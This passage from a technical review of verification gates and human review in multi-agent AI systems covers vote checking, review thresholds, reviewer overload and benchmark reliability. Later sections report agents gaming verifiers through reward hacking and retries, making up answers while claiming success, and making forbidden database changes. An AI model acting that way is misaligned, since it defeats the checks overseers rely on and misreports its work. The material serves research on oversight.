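| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Check close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Check at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Check where the expected gain is highest | 7.93% | 6.73% |
| Share of cases checked | 26.15% | 24.06% |

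When the evidence misleads 90% of the voters, checking close votes does worse than checking at random, because most close votes are 6–3 and a 6–3 majority is usually right. The best rule is to check the unanimous votes first, then the 5–4 votes.

A verifier that reads the same flawed source can increase the share of wrong answers. If it is always wrong when the evidence is flawed, checking every case in the 80% scenario leaves 11.80% of answers wrong, slightly more than with no checks. Checking only the 5–4 votes leaves 10.39% wrong.

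These calculations didn't use a language model, and Krishnamaneni and Kurni chose the error rates by hand. In practice, a designer doesn't know how often agents share flawed evidence or how badly it misleads them. The designer could estimate this by labelling a sample of claims at each vote margin, including the unanimous ones. The gate should also record the voters' sources, to detect when they all relied on the same page.

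### Placing correctors in a network

In some systems, agents repeatedly revise their answers after reading one another's, and a few better-informed agents (correctors) pull the rest towards the truth. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models each agent's belief as a number and asks where to put a limited number of correctors. A greedy method adds correctors one at a time, putting each where it helps most given those already placed. It achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement, because each corrector helps less when more are already in place.

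The guarantee applies to coherence, a substitute measure, and not directly to the agents' squared error. In one six-agent example, the placement with better coherence had a larger expected squared error.

Itkin also shows that late correction can make this model unstable. In its simplest form:

next error = current error − *α* × the error from *ℓ* rounds ago

Suppose an estimate has been 10 too high for several rounds, and each correction removes the full error from two rounds earlier (*α* = 1, *ℓ* = 2). The error then goes 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, the model is stable only if *α* is below about 0.618.

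There is little evidence that natural factual errors behave like this. In Itkin's experiment with numerical estimates, a longer delay clearly produced larger swings in five of six language models. But external code calculated each correction and the prompt told the agents to follow it, so the experiment itself imposed the rule that caused the swings. A separate study of 400 factual questions compared immediate checking with a delay of five rounds. Agents often declined to answer, and on both question sets their errors could have fluctuated either less or more, given the uncertainty in the results. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, from 11.8% to 11.1% on one set and from 7.75% to 7.81% on the other.

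*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) shows that the greedy guarantee also holds when correctors differ in price and strength, if the method also tries every possible starting group of up to three correctors. Whether to use many cheap correctors or a few strong ones depends on how quickly quality rises with price. On a factual checking task, Qwen3 models improved from 0.86 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 at 1.7 billion, then levelled off at about 0.95, which favours many small correctors. In predicting a program's output, small correctors would be useless, because models up to 1.7 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the 14-billion model reached 0.72.

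Where a gate is placed may matter little if it checks evidence. When agents voted without evidence and copied their neighbours, placing correctors at the best-connected positions instead of at random made the truth 75 percentage points more likely to win. This advantage disappeared when every agent had the full evidence.

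## When should an uncertain claim go to a human reviewer?

A gate should send a claim to a person when the harm the reviewer is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort of the review. The harm prevented depends on how many false claims reviewers catch, and people who check AI output often miss plausible errors while feeling confident. Reviewers also don't carefully check more work when the queue grows. At one software company, the load per reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer commented on no more work than before.

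### A threshold for review

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *L* the loss if a false claim passes, *r* the share of false claims that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of a review. If the gate forwards the claim unchecked, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks a reviewer, the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, because the reviewer will miss some false claims. Review is the better choice when:

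*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*rL*)

Anand and Singh's rule for a single automated check has the same form. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer catches 80% of false claims and a review costs 10. If a false claim would do 50 of harm, review is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the claim is false, is above 0.25. If later claims depend on it and raise the harm to 200, the threshold falls to 0.0625. A claim with a 10% chance of being false should therefore go to a reviewer only in the second case.

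Reviewers also reject some true claims. Let *f* be the share of true claims they reject and *W* the loss from each one. The rule becomes:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

With *f* at 5% and *W* at 40, the two thresholds rise slightly, to 0.29 and 0.07. The gate can also hold a claim without asking anyone, which loses *W* if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Comparing the three options gives these ranges for *p*:

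| Cheapest option | Harm of 50 | Harm of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the claim | Below 0.29 | Below 0.07 |
| Send it to a reviewer | 0.29 to 0.58 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Hold it without review | Above 0.58 | Above 0.36 |

A claim that is very probably false isn't worth a reviewer's time unless wrongly discarding it would have serious consequences. The ranges make sense only if *p* is a calibrated probability.

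The gate can also choose how thorough a review to request. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counts a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line of a draft takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer in this experiment was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

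At those rates, a single lookup is worthwhile once the chance of an error passes about 1.6%, and the other eight are worthwhile only above about 5.9%. Between those figures, the best choice is to check only the most doubtful line. Human reviewers may pick the right line less often, so a designer would have to measure how often they do.

### Letting the system abstain

Another way to route claims is to let the fact-checking model decide when a claim is uncertain. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested an agent that can search the web, search scholarly papers and run code. After up to eight rounds, the agent labels a claim confirmed, refuted or uncertain, and adds a confidence score, a source level and a short reason. The model chooses the "uncertain" label by judging whether the evidence is good enough, without a formula or threshold.

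Yang used 95 claims, 57 of them true, and compared the agent with simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.4. The reported rates imply these counts:

| System | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's agent | 87 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 92 | 3 | 0 |

The agent answered 93.7% of the claims (its coverage) and got 97.8% of those right. If the six uncertain claims count as failures, its accuracy is 91.6%. The gap between the two accuracy figures doesn't measure the benefit of abstaining, because the lower one counts the uncertain claims as failures even if the agent could have answered them correctly. A fairer test would make the agent answer those six claims too. If it got them all right, abstaining would not have prevented any errors.

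The web search version made the same number of errors and left nothing for a person to do. In the first illustration, six reviews cost 60 and catching a false claim is worth 40 on average, so at least two of the agent's six answers would have to be wrong for the reviews to be worth their cost. If the harm from a false claim were 200, one wrong answer would be enough to justify the reviews.

Five of the six uncertain claims rested on web pages, news or forums, but the agent put most of its other claims in that category too. This weakens Yang's inference that the agent abstains when its evidence is weak.

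Designers often plot the error rate against coverage, starting with the claims the system is most confident about. A system with useful confidence scores makes few errors at low coverage. A smaller area under this curve is better, and it was 0.018 for Yang's agent, 0.008 for web search and 0.005 for the model without tools. The agent's figure appears to count abstentions as errors, which puts it at a disadvantage. Even so, the results give little reason to prefer the model's own choice to a threshold that is set from labelled claims and can be adjusted to the reviewers' available time.

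### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't settle a claim without the fact that decides it. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) describes two versions of an invented company project. The text of all 26 Word documents is the same in both versions, but a separate data file gives different results for the supplier's background check, so one version should be approved and the other sent back for changes. A person or model who reads only the Word documents will get at least one of them wrong.

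*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The Boeing reviewer had this problem. If a company restates its accounts and two official figures disagree, the gate could give a human reviewer something like this (the restated figure is invented):

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | Boeing's cost of goods sold in the fiscal year of this filing was $63.1 billion |
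| Evidence | The cost line in the original filing, and a later filing that gives $64.4 billion for the same year |
| Reason for doubt | The two official figures disagree |
| Dependents | The growth rate, the explanation for it and the final report |
| Options | Keep the figure, replace it, report both or hold the claim |

Giving the reviewer the reason for doubt saves time, because they don't have to recheck the company, the year and the units to find the problem. Listing what depends on the claim shows them how much care the decision deserves.

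Quinto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a workflow reviews one claim from a draft paper. Fixed code first checks that the claim names its support and that the source notes and a citation locator exist. If anything is missing, the workflow records the claim as unresolved and stops, so nobody has to judge it without its evidence.

Otherwise, a language model labels the claim supported, weakly supported, unsupported, overstated or in need of human review. The author can accept that label, revise the claim, postpone it or ask a panel. In the example, the model labels the claim weakly supported, the author asks the panel, and the panel postpones the decision until someone has done more work on the sources.

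The workflow saves the material available for the decision as a *context snapshot* and links the outcome to it. If the decision turns out to be wrong, an investigator can tell whether the author overlooked a source or never had it. The panel's record also includes the arguments for and against.

This is a useful template for the record, but it wouldn't save much reviewer time because the author has to rule on every claim the model labels, even the supported ones. The example also doesn't show the author which later claims depend on this one. Quinto and colleagues haven't built or tested it.

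### How well do people catch AI errors?

In the illustration, reviewers catch 80% of false claims. If they catch only 40%, the thresholds double to 0.5 and 0.125, and many reviews are no longer worthwhile.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had that evidence but misread it. This suggests that a gate should ask reviewers a specific question, such as whether a figure matches a particular line of a filing, instead of just asking them to check the claim.

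A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw the usual long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. The time saved is valuable, though the extra confidence could make people less willing to look again.

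Studies of how seeing a gate's trust score affects reviewers are hard to find, but older work on automated advice suggests caution about showing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

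A score of 0.94 on a false claim could have the same effect. A cautious design would show the reviewer the evidence and the reason for doubt, and reveal the score only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The EU's AI Act takes a weaker approach, requiring human overseers to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

These experiments may not predict how well a company's own reviewers will do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A professional who knows Boeing's accounts might catch more errors than a study participant, or fewer at the end of a long day.

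*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing. One way to test reviewers is to mix known false claims into the queue and remove them before any later step uses them. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted claims, the estimated catch rate, *r*, is 0.8, with a plausible range of about 0.67 to 0.89. The planted claims should resemble the errors the workflow makes, or the estimate will be too high.

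### When the queue grows

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that set out to double its output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

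| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, the number with a commented review rose by roughly two-thirds in absolute terms, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed review as before and passed most of the extra work with little or no discussion.

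A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Quality also didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the missing reviews may never have caught much. But these measures don't count undiscovered defects, and He, Agarwal and colleagues don't rule out a loss of quality. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

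Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often. Most (56%) agreed that code review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed.

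Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. These findings are self-reported, and most people who received the survey didn't answer it.

One interviewee said that reviewers used to go easier on colleagues who usually wrote good code. This doesn't work when a reviewer can't tell how much of the work the colleague checked. A gate that relies on an agent's track record has a similar problem when the agent's model has just changed.

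Reviewer time therefore has to enter the rule as a limit as well as a cost. When reviewers can't get through every claim above the threshold, the gate should rank claims by the expected harm prevented per minute:

priority = *p* × *r* × *L* / minutes needed

Suppose one claim has a 30% chance of being false, would cause 50 units of harm if it is, and takes 5 minutes to check. Another has a 10% chance of being false, would cause 200 units of harm, and takes 10 minutes. With *r* at 0.8, checking the first prevents 12 units of expected harm, or 2.4 per minute, and checking the second prevents 16, or 1.6 per minute. The reviewer should therefore check the first claim first.

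Sending more claims to a reviewer can reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 claims, six of them false, and catches 80% of the false ones, or about five. If the gate lowers its threshold and sends 60 claims, nine of them false, and rushing cuts the catch rate to 40%, the reviewer catches fewer than four. He, Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure catch rates, so how steeply the rate falls in practice is unknown.

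Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes dividing review of AI-assisted research into three tiers to protect people's attention. The examples apply the tiers to the Boeing report:

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Consistency, format and basic statistics | Recalculate the growth rate |
| Sampling | People inspect random results and flagged ones | Check a few forwarded claims and the disputed cost figure |
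| Full review | People examine high-stakes claims thoroughly | Examine the explanation for the rise in costs |

Work would also stop for a human check when a project moves to a new stage, the agent's confidence drops too low, a set number of experiments or computing hours is reached, or a result looks abnormal. Agents could explore ideas freely, but review would be stricter once somebody wants to assert a result. Mo would allow lighter review for agents that have done well in a field.

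The random samples are the most useful part for a gate because they are the only human check on claims the gate passed. But reviewers have to check many claims to establish that the error rate is low. If they find no errors in 50 randomly chosen claims, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, close to the illustrative threshold for a claim with many dependents.

Mo also proposes that when an early result changes, software should flag everything that depends on it for review, though this is untested. Sending all of it to people could overwhelm reviewers, so automated checks should handle any recalculated figures first.

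### Replacing the review step

If people are short of time, a company might let an AI do the review. Canale tested this on 300 invented projects, such as buying a product or building an application. Each project went through five or six reviews, on subjects such as security, contracts and costs. The AI reviewer had to choose a decision, list the problems and required actions, quote the evidence exactly and stay within its authority.

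| Result | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Script without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the right decision | 100% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Reviews that met every requirement | 95.0% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 100% |
| Projects in which every review did | 76.9% | 42.3% | 24.7% | 100% |

Success on single reviews does not reliably predict success on whole projects. The models were also inconsistent between runs. When Canale ran 15 of the projects three more times, Gemini met every requirement in all three runs on nine projects, GPT-5.6 Luna on three and DeepSeek on none.

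About four-fifths of the failed reviews failed only on evidence, and some of those failures were trivial. In one, Gemini made the right decision but quoted two correct values in the wrong order. More serious errors were rare. GPT-5.6 Luna approved one contract review although a required data agreement was missing, and DeepSeek approved one project whose network addresses overlapped.

The script's perfect score shows that the task was easier than ordinary review. Canale supplied the rules as executable code and the facts as structured data, so the reviewer didn't have to interpret a policy or find a fact in a long document. When a workflow's rules and facts are in that form, a script is the better reviewer. The test doesn't show how the models would handle the disputed claims that a gate normally sends to a person, and it included no human reviewers for comparison.

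Canale also explains why automating most reviews may save less work than expected. With *q* as the share of cases that still go to people, the human time per case is:

*q* × time per exception + (1 − *q*) × time per routine case + rework + share of upkeep

The cases sent to human reviewers are usually the hard ones. Suppose 20% of cases go to reviewers, and these cases took twice the average time before the software was introduced. They then accounted for 40% of the original hours. If each one now takes 50% longer, perhaps because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the software did, they take up 60% of the original hours.

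Suppose that before a gate was added, people checked 1,000 claims a month at 6 minutes each, which took 100 hours. The gate now sends them 200 hard claims, which take 18 minutes each, or 60 hours. If they also spend a minute signing off each of the other 800, that adds about 13 hours. Maintaining the gate takes another 30 hours a month, bringing the total to about 103 hours, slightly more than before.

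Canale calculates how much work is left for people in hypothetical scenarios that each start with 140 full-time jobs and in which about 23% of cases are sent to people. The remaining work ranges from about 44 full-time jobs to 169, depending on the assumptions about exceptions, sign-offs, rework and upkeep.

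## How do gates perform in complete agent systems, and where do they fail?

Results from complete systems are mixed. Gates on customer-service agents didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes to a database, while checks on intermediate results probably helped agents in two tests of long tasks. These results need caution because many recorded benchmark successes fail a second check. Gates fail when they share the agent's errors, miss claims, lack evidence, block correct work or become a target for the agent.

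### Gates that barely reduced forbidden changes

Im tested verification, correction and safe termination on 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks in tau2-bench, a simulation in which an agent talks to a customer and can change a company's database. In many of the tasks, company policy forbids what the customer wants, so the agent should refuse. Two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, ran every task three times in each of four setups, for 2,160 episodes in total.

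| Setup | What happens when the verifier rejects a change |
|---|---|
| No gates | There is no verifier, so every change goes through |
| Verification | The gate logs the rejection, and the change goes through |
| Verification and correction | The agent gets up to two more tries, then its last draft goes through |
| All three gates | The agent gets up to two more tries, then the gate blocks the change and ends the episode |

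Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), and 58 of these were at the airline. With all three gates, the reported differences imply 54 forbidden changes, a reduction that could easily be due to chance. The gates may also have done harm. When GPT-4.1 worked for the shop, 17 episodes succeeded only without the gates and four only with them. This difference wasn't significant either after Im corrected for making eight comparisons.

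Im traced two of the shop failures to the evidence the verifier received, which was the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one episode, the order's status came at character 950 of a lookup result, so the verifier didn't receive it and repeatedly rejected a valid change. In the other, the summary had dropped the early messages in which the customer proved their identity. At the shop, 59.4% of lookup results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% at the airline. Im didn't retest with a repaired verifier, so it's unclear how much of the harm this defect caused.

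Missing evidence is a less convincing explanation for the forbidden changes that got through. With all three gates on, every change needed the verifier's approval, so the verifier must have approved all 54 forbidden changes. Showing it more text might not have helped much, because a judge using the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, read full transcripts and the policy and still passed all 11 episodes in which human reviewers had confirmed a forbidden change.

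### Four ways to score the same episode

Im scored every episode in four ways. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one. A model judge reads the transcript, and a second version of the judge also reads the policy. The fourth method, a write check, uses no model and compares whether the task calls for a change with whether one happened.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark marked as failures. The write check's results matched the benchmark's on 76.1% of episodes and the judge's on 78.2%.

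Two people labelled 120 episodes, without seeing these verdicts, to find out which method was right. Im also tried stronger judges on these 120 episodes. The judges in this table saw full transcripts, and the first column of results is weighted to represent the full set of episodes.

| Method | Agrees with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Wrong decisions about a change caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
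|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 81.8% | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 60.4% | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 73.7% | 34 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 58.0% | 51 | 0 | 40 |

The write check was certain to catch all 11 forbidden changes, the result Im stresses, because an episode counted as one of the 11 only if the task called for no change. The 53 wrong decisions are a better test, and the write check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent made a change that the task called for but got its content or timing wrong.

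Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. None of the four original methods judged compliance more accurately than a rule that calls every episode compliant, which is right 68.8% of the time. The two human reviewers agreed on compliance in only 74.2% of episodes, even after clarifying the criterion.

The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed both traced episodes in which the gate had stopped valid work, because the conversations ended politely. A designer who used that judge to evaluate these gates would have missed the problem.

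### Checks inside long tasks

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, let a program decide where an agent's checks should go. The program studies failures on one to ten long tasks, proposes changes to the harness and keeps those that meet its test criteria. For three tests of memory, it kept these checks:

| Test | What the check does | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench, questions about records of an agent's tool use | Compares a note with the record it came from | When the agent writes the note |
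| LoCoMo, questions about long conversations | Compares each claim with the passages found for it | When the agent combines partial answers |
| UltraHorizon, working out an environment's hidden rules | Replays all the relevant observations against a proposed rule | Before the agent commits to the rule |

The LoCoMo check, a claim judge, ran on only 12–13% of the test questions and edited claims on 4–5%. To measure the value of checking, Parashar and colleagues switched off the checks in two of the finished systems and changed nothing else.

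| Test | Original memory system | Vestrum without checks | Vestrum with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraHorizon, one type of environment | 56.5 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| LoCoMo | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% |

The score fell in all three repeats of both tests when the checks were switched off. If the checks made no difference and the repeats were independent, six falls out of six would happen only 1.6% of the time. The checks therefore probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The three falls on UltraHorizon were 3.8, 1.9 and 14.3 points, so one repeat accounts for most of the average. On LoCoMo, the fall of 1.9 points is about 18 of 956 questions, and some of it may come from another check that was switched off at the same time.

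The other gains are weaker evidence about gates. On AMA-Bench, the full system beat the original by 12.1 points in one run and 10.0 in another, but only the first result was statistically significant when Parashar and colleagues counted wins and losses by episode. They didn't test the system's memory check separately. On eight software tasks from Terminal-Bench, the agent passed 70.3% of tests instead of 63.7%. Vestrum had added a gate that required the agent to write a test script before editing certain files, but during development the agent was already doing this because of another change, so the gate had nothing to block.

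Vestrum dropped auditors that reviewed every finished answer. On AMA-Bench, one such auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing five and breaking nine. On LoCoMo, another changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse. In three of those six, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer was uncertain.

Parashar and colleagues take this as evidence for checking early, but the numbers are small. If auditors were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least as uneven as 15 to seven would occur about 13% of the time. A LoCoMo system with two of the rejected auditors also scored higher overall than the one Vestrum kept (82.2% against 80.3%), although other parts of the systems may explain the difference. The auditors used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models might break fewer correct answers.

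### How many successes hold up?

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined whether recorded successes deserve to count. They ran five models on 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and repeated 50 of the tasks five times with each model. The original runs of those 50 tasks included 84 passes, which went through four checks:

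| Check | Passes that failed it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved output | 34 |
| Trace the answer to a calculation or a permitted source | 31 |
| Compare the agent's claim of success with the regraded result | 7 |
| Repeat the task and see whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) | 20 |

Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks, but the other 65 weren't all wrong. Ten of the 34 grading failures occurred because the grader couldn't run offline, and in 23 the rerun grader marked the recorded pass as a failure. In 22 of the 31 failures on the second check, the agent had copied or made up the answer without doing the required work. The other nine had no usable trace.

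The repeatability check was too lenient in one respect, because it compared the five repeats only with one another and not with the recorded score. One of the 19 passes that survived the check had full marks on record but scored zero in all five repeats.

On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) cleared the same checks. Instability was the main problem there, as 68 of the passes changed to a fail in at least one run. Sediqin and colleagues used a model to help with the second and third checks, but 87% of the rejected passes on Terminal-Bench failed the first or fourth check, which decide by fixed rules.

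These results matter when testing a gate because a benchmark success may come from luck or a grading error. Suppose 25 of 100 tasks are coin flips and the other 75 always give the same result. Two runs of the same system will differ by five or more passes about 20% of the time, so a gate that appears to add five passes in a single comparison may have had no effect.

Repeated runs help, but five may not be enough to classify a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 22 of 87 tasks in one set of repeats. In another set, which covered 50 of those tasks, it changed band on 23, when the first rate would have given about 13. After comparing several gates, a designer should also rerun the best-scoring one, because the top result in a single round probably includes some luck.

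### The gate makes the same mistakes as the agent

Gates can remove errors without restoring the right values, rely on false evidence, and depend on reviewers who miss mistakes. Another recurring weakness is that the verifier may accept a false claim for the same reason the agent made it.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the verifier had written it, even after the analysis adjusted for verifiers that accept too many answers in general and for errors that are hard for any model to spot.

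The usual remedy is a verifier from another model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checking across families also offered the largest potential gains. Im's gates lacked this protection because GPT-4.1 mini checked its own work in half of the episodes and the work of a closely related model in the rest.

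A second model from the same family can still be useful if it is given a different task. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that it can look up a source, recalculate a result, or investigate a disagreement between several attempts that a model writing one answer may never detect. The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of model, since a different model using the same faulty source would probably repeat the error.

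### A claim never reaches the gate

A gate can't check a claim that its extractor misses. How often this happens depends on the text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 15 answers that yielded 410 claims found only three missing. For long research reports, *DEER* (2025) estimates that its checking covers about 91% of the claims that could be verified. If a gate catches 80% of the false claims it checks but checks 91% of all claims, it catches about 73% of the false ones, assuming the missed claims are no more likely to be false than the rest.

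A gate can also miss an unsupported claim that has been merged with others. In 50 sets of extracted claims, *MedRAGChecker* (2026) found eight sets that merged several facts into one claim, 12 that split a fact too finely and three that included an invented claim. It treats merging as a minor problem, because a checker can still confirm a merged claim if every part has support. But *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its verifier sometimes marked compound claims as supported when the evidence covered only part of them.

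Omissions are even harder to catch, because the text contains no claim to extract. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this weakness in model judges that check AI-written notes of medical consultations. One remedy is to also list the facts in the consultation and check whether the note includes them. The system in that study supports each listed fact with a quotation. A clinician checked ten of these facts and found that the quotation supported every one, but an extractor that is right only 80% or 90% of the time could plausibly get all ten right too.

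### The gate lacks the evidence it needs

In the shop episodes that Im traced, the evidence existed but didn't reach the verifier. A gate can reduce this problem by fetching the field it needs instead of cutting every message at the same length. It should also treat a status missing from its input as unchecked rather than wrong, as PRIME's ledger does.

Asking the same tool again is less reliable. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents corrupted tool results and tested whether repeating the query helped them answer questions. It helped Qwen2.5-7B but made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Even Qwen benefited mainly on questions it could already answer from memory, and on the others repeating the query made no difference or did harm. When the first source is unreliable, a gate should therefore query a second one.

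Better-organised evidence can also prevent a deadlock. With an early version of Vestrum's UltraHorizon gate, the agent committed to an answer in only two of six episodes, because it couldn't write a rule the gate would accept. When the agent also had tables of its observations, it committed in five of six. However, its score in a clean rerun only matched that of the system without the gate.

### The gate blocks correct work

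A designer who tests a gate only on errors won't notice if it also rejects correct claims. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to check other agents' work. The program rejected a permitted database query because the agent had left the query tool off a list of allowed tools. The agent had tested its program, but never on a complete valid solution.

Testing gates on correct work, including solutions that take an unexpected route, reveals false alarms, but designers still have to fix the gates. VerifierBench includes such tests among its 4,993 test cases for 222 tasks, which cover reference solutions, valid alternatives and ordinary errors. For the Boeing gate, a designer could include the right cost in thousands, the right cost rounded to the nearest billion, and a correct figure from a later filing.

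One fix is to let the gate intervene less often. Vestrum tried an AMA-Bench auditor that reviewed only questions about counts and states and kept the draft answer unless the record contradicted it. This auditor changed 12 answers instead of 82, repairing six and breaking four, a net gain of two, though the sample is small. By contrast, a gate that required enough distinct observations before each commitment delayed answers in every development episode on UltraHorizon, and the score fell from 36.7 to 26.7.

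### Agents learn to satisfy the check

An agent trained to get high scores from a gate may learn what the gate rewards rather than how to do the task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to cite the right causes in its explanations. One verifier rewarded the right causes but didn't penalise extra ones. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.974 with this verifier, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.692. The average number of causes it cited had risen from 6.1 to 7.4. Training with an exact check raised the true score to 0.871.

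A better verifier helps even when an exact one isn't available. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two verifiers with the majority vote of a panel of reference judges. The stronger verifier agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and its training scores stayed close to the panel's. But the panel still rejected 15–28% of the criteria that this verifier newly credited during training.

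Even an accurate check can encourage less useful answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training a model with a reward for factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but its answers were preferred to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Some of the added facts were true but less relevant. When the reward also covered relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the preference rate reached 54.4%. A gate that counts supported claims could similarly encourage an agent to fill a report with facts that are easy to support but not useful.

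*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a related problem, in which rewarding a model based on claim-by-claim scores made its text vaguer. Answers kept more detail when the reward was all-or-nothing and depended on not contradicting the evidence. In *Gaia2* (2026), a tool-using agent learned during training to pass when it should have failed, and an extra check on the style of its output stopped this. An agent that tries to evade a gate can look for anything the gate doesn't check, so important actions need other safeguards too.

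An agent can get a false claim past a gate by retrying, without any training to do so. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 5% of false claims and an agent submits three different drafts of the same one. If the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one draft gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Limiting retries or requiring new evidence with each one would reduce this risk.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that as an agent learns to pass a gate, its new outputs contain fewer of the errors the gate should catch. This can make the gate harder to test. If one claim in 1,000 has such an error, a random sample of 500 will contain none about 61% of the time. A sample without errors can't show whether the gate still catches them, and they could return when the designer changes the agent's model. The designer should therefore keep a set of old errors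 and run the gate on them after every change.
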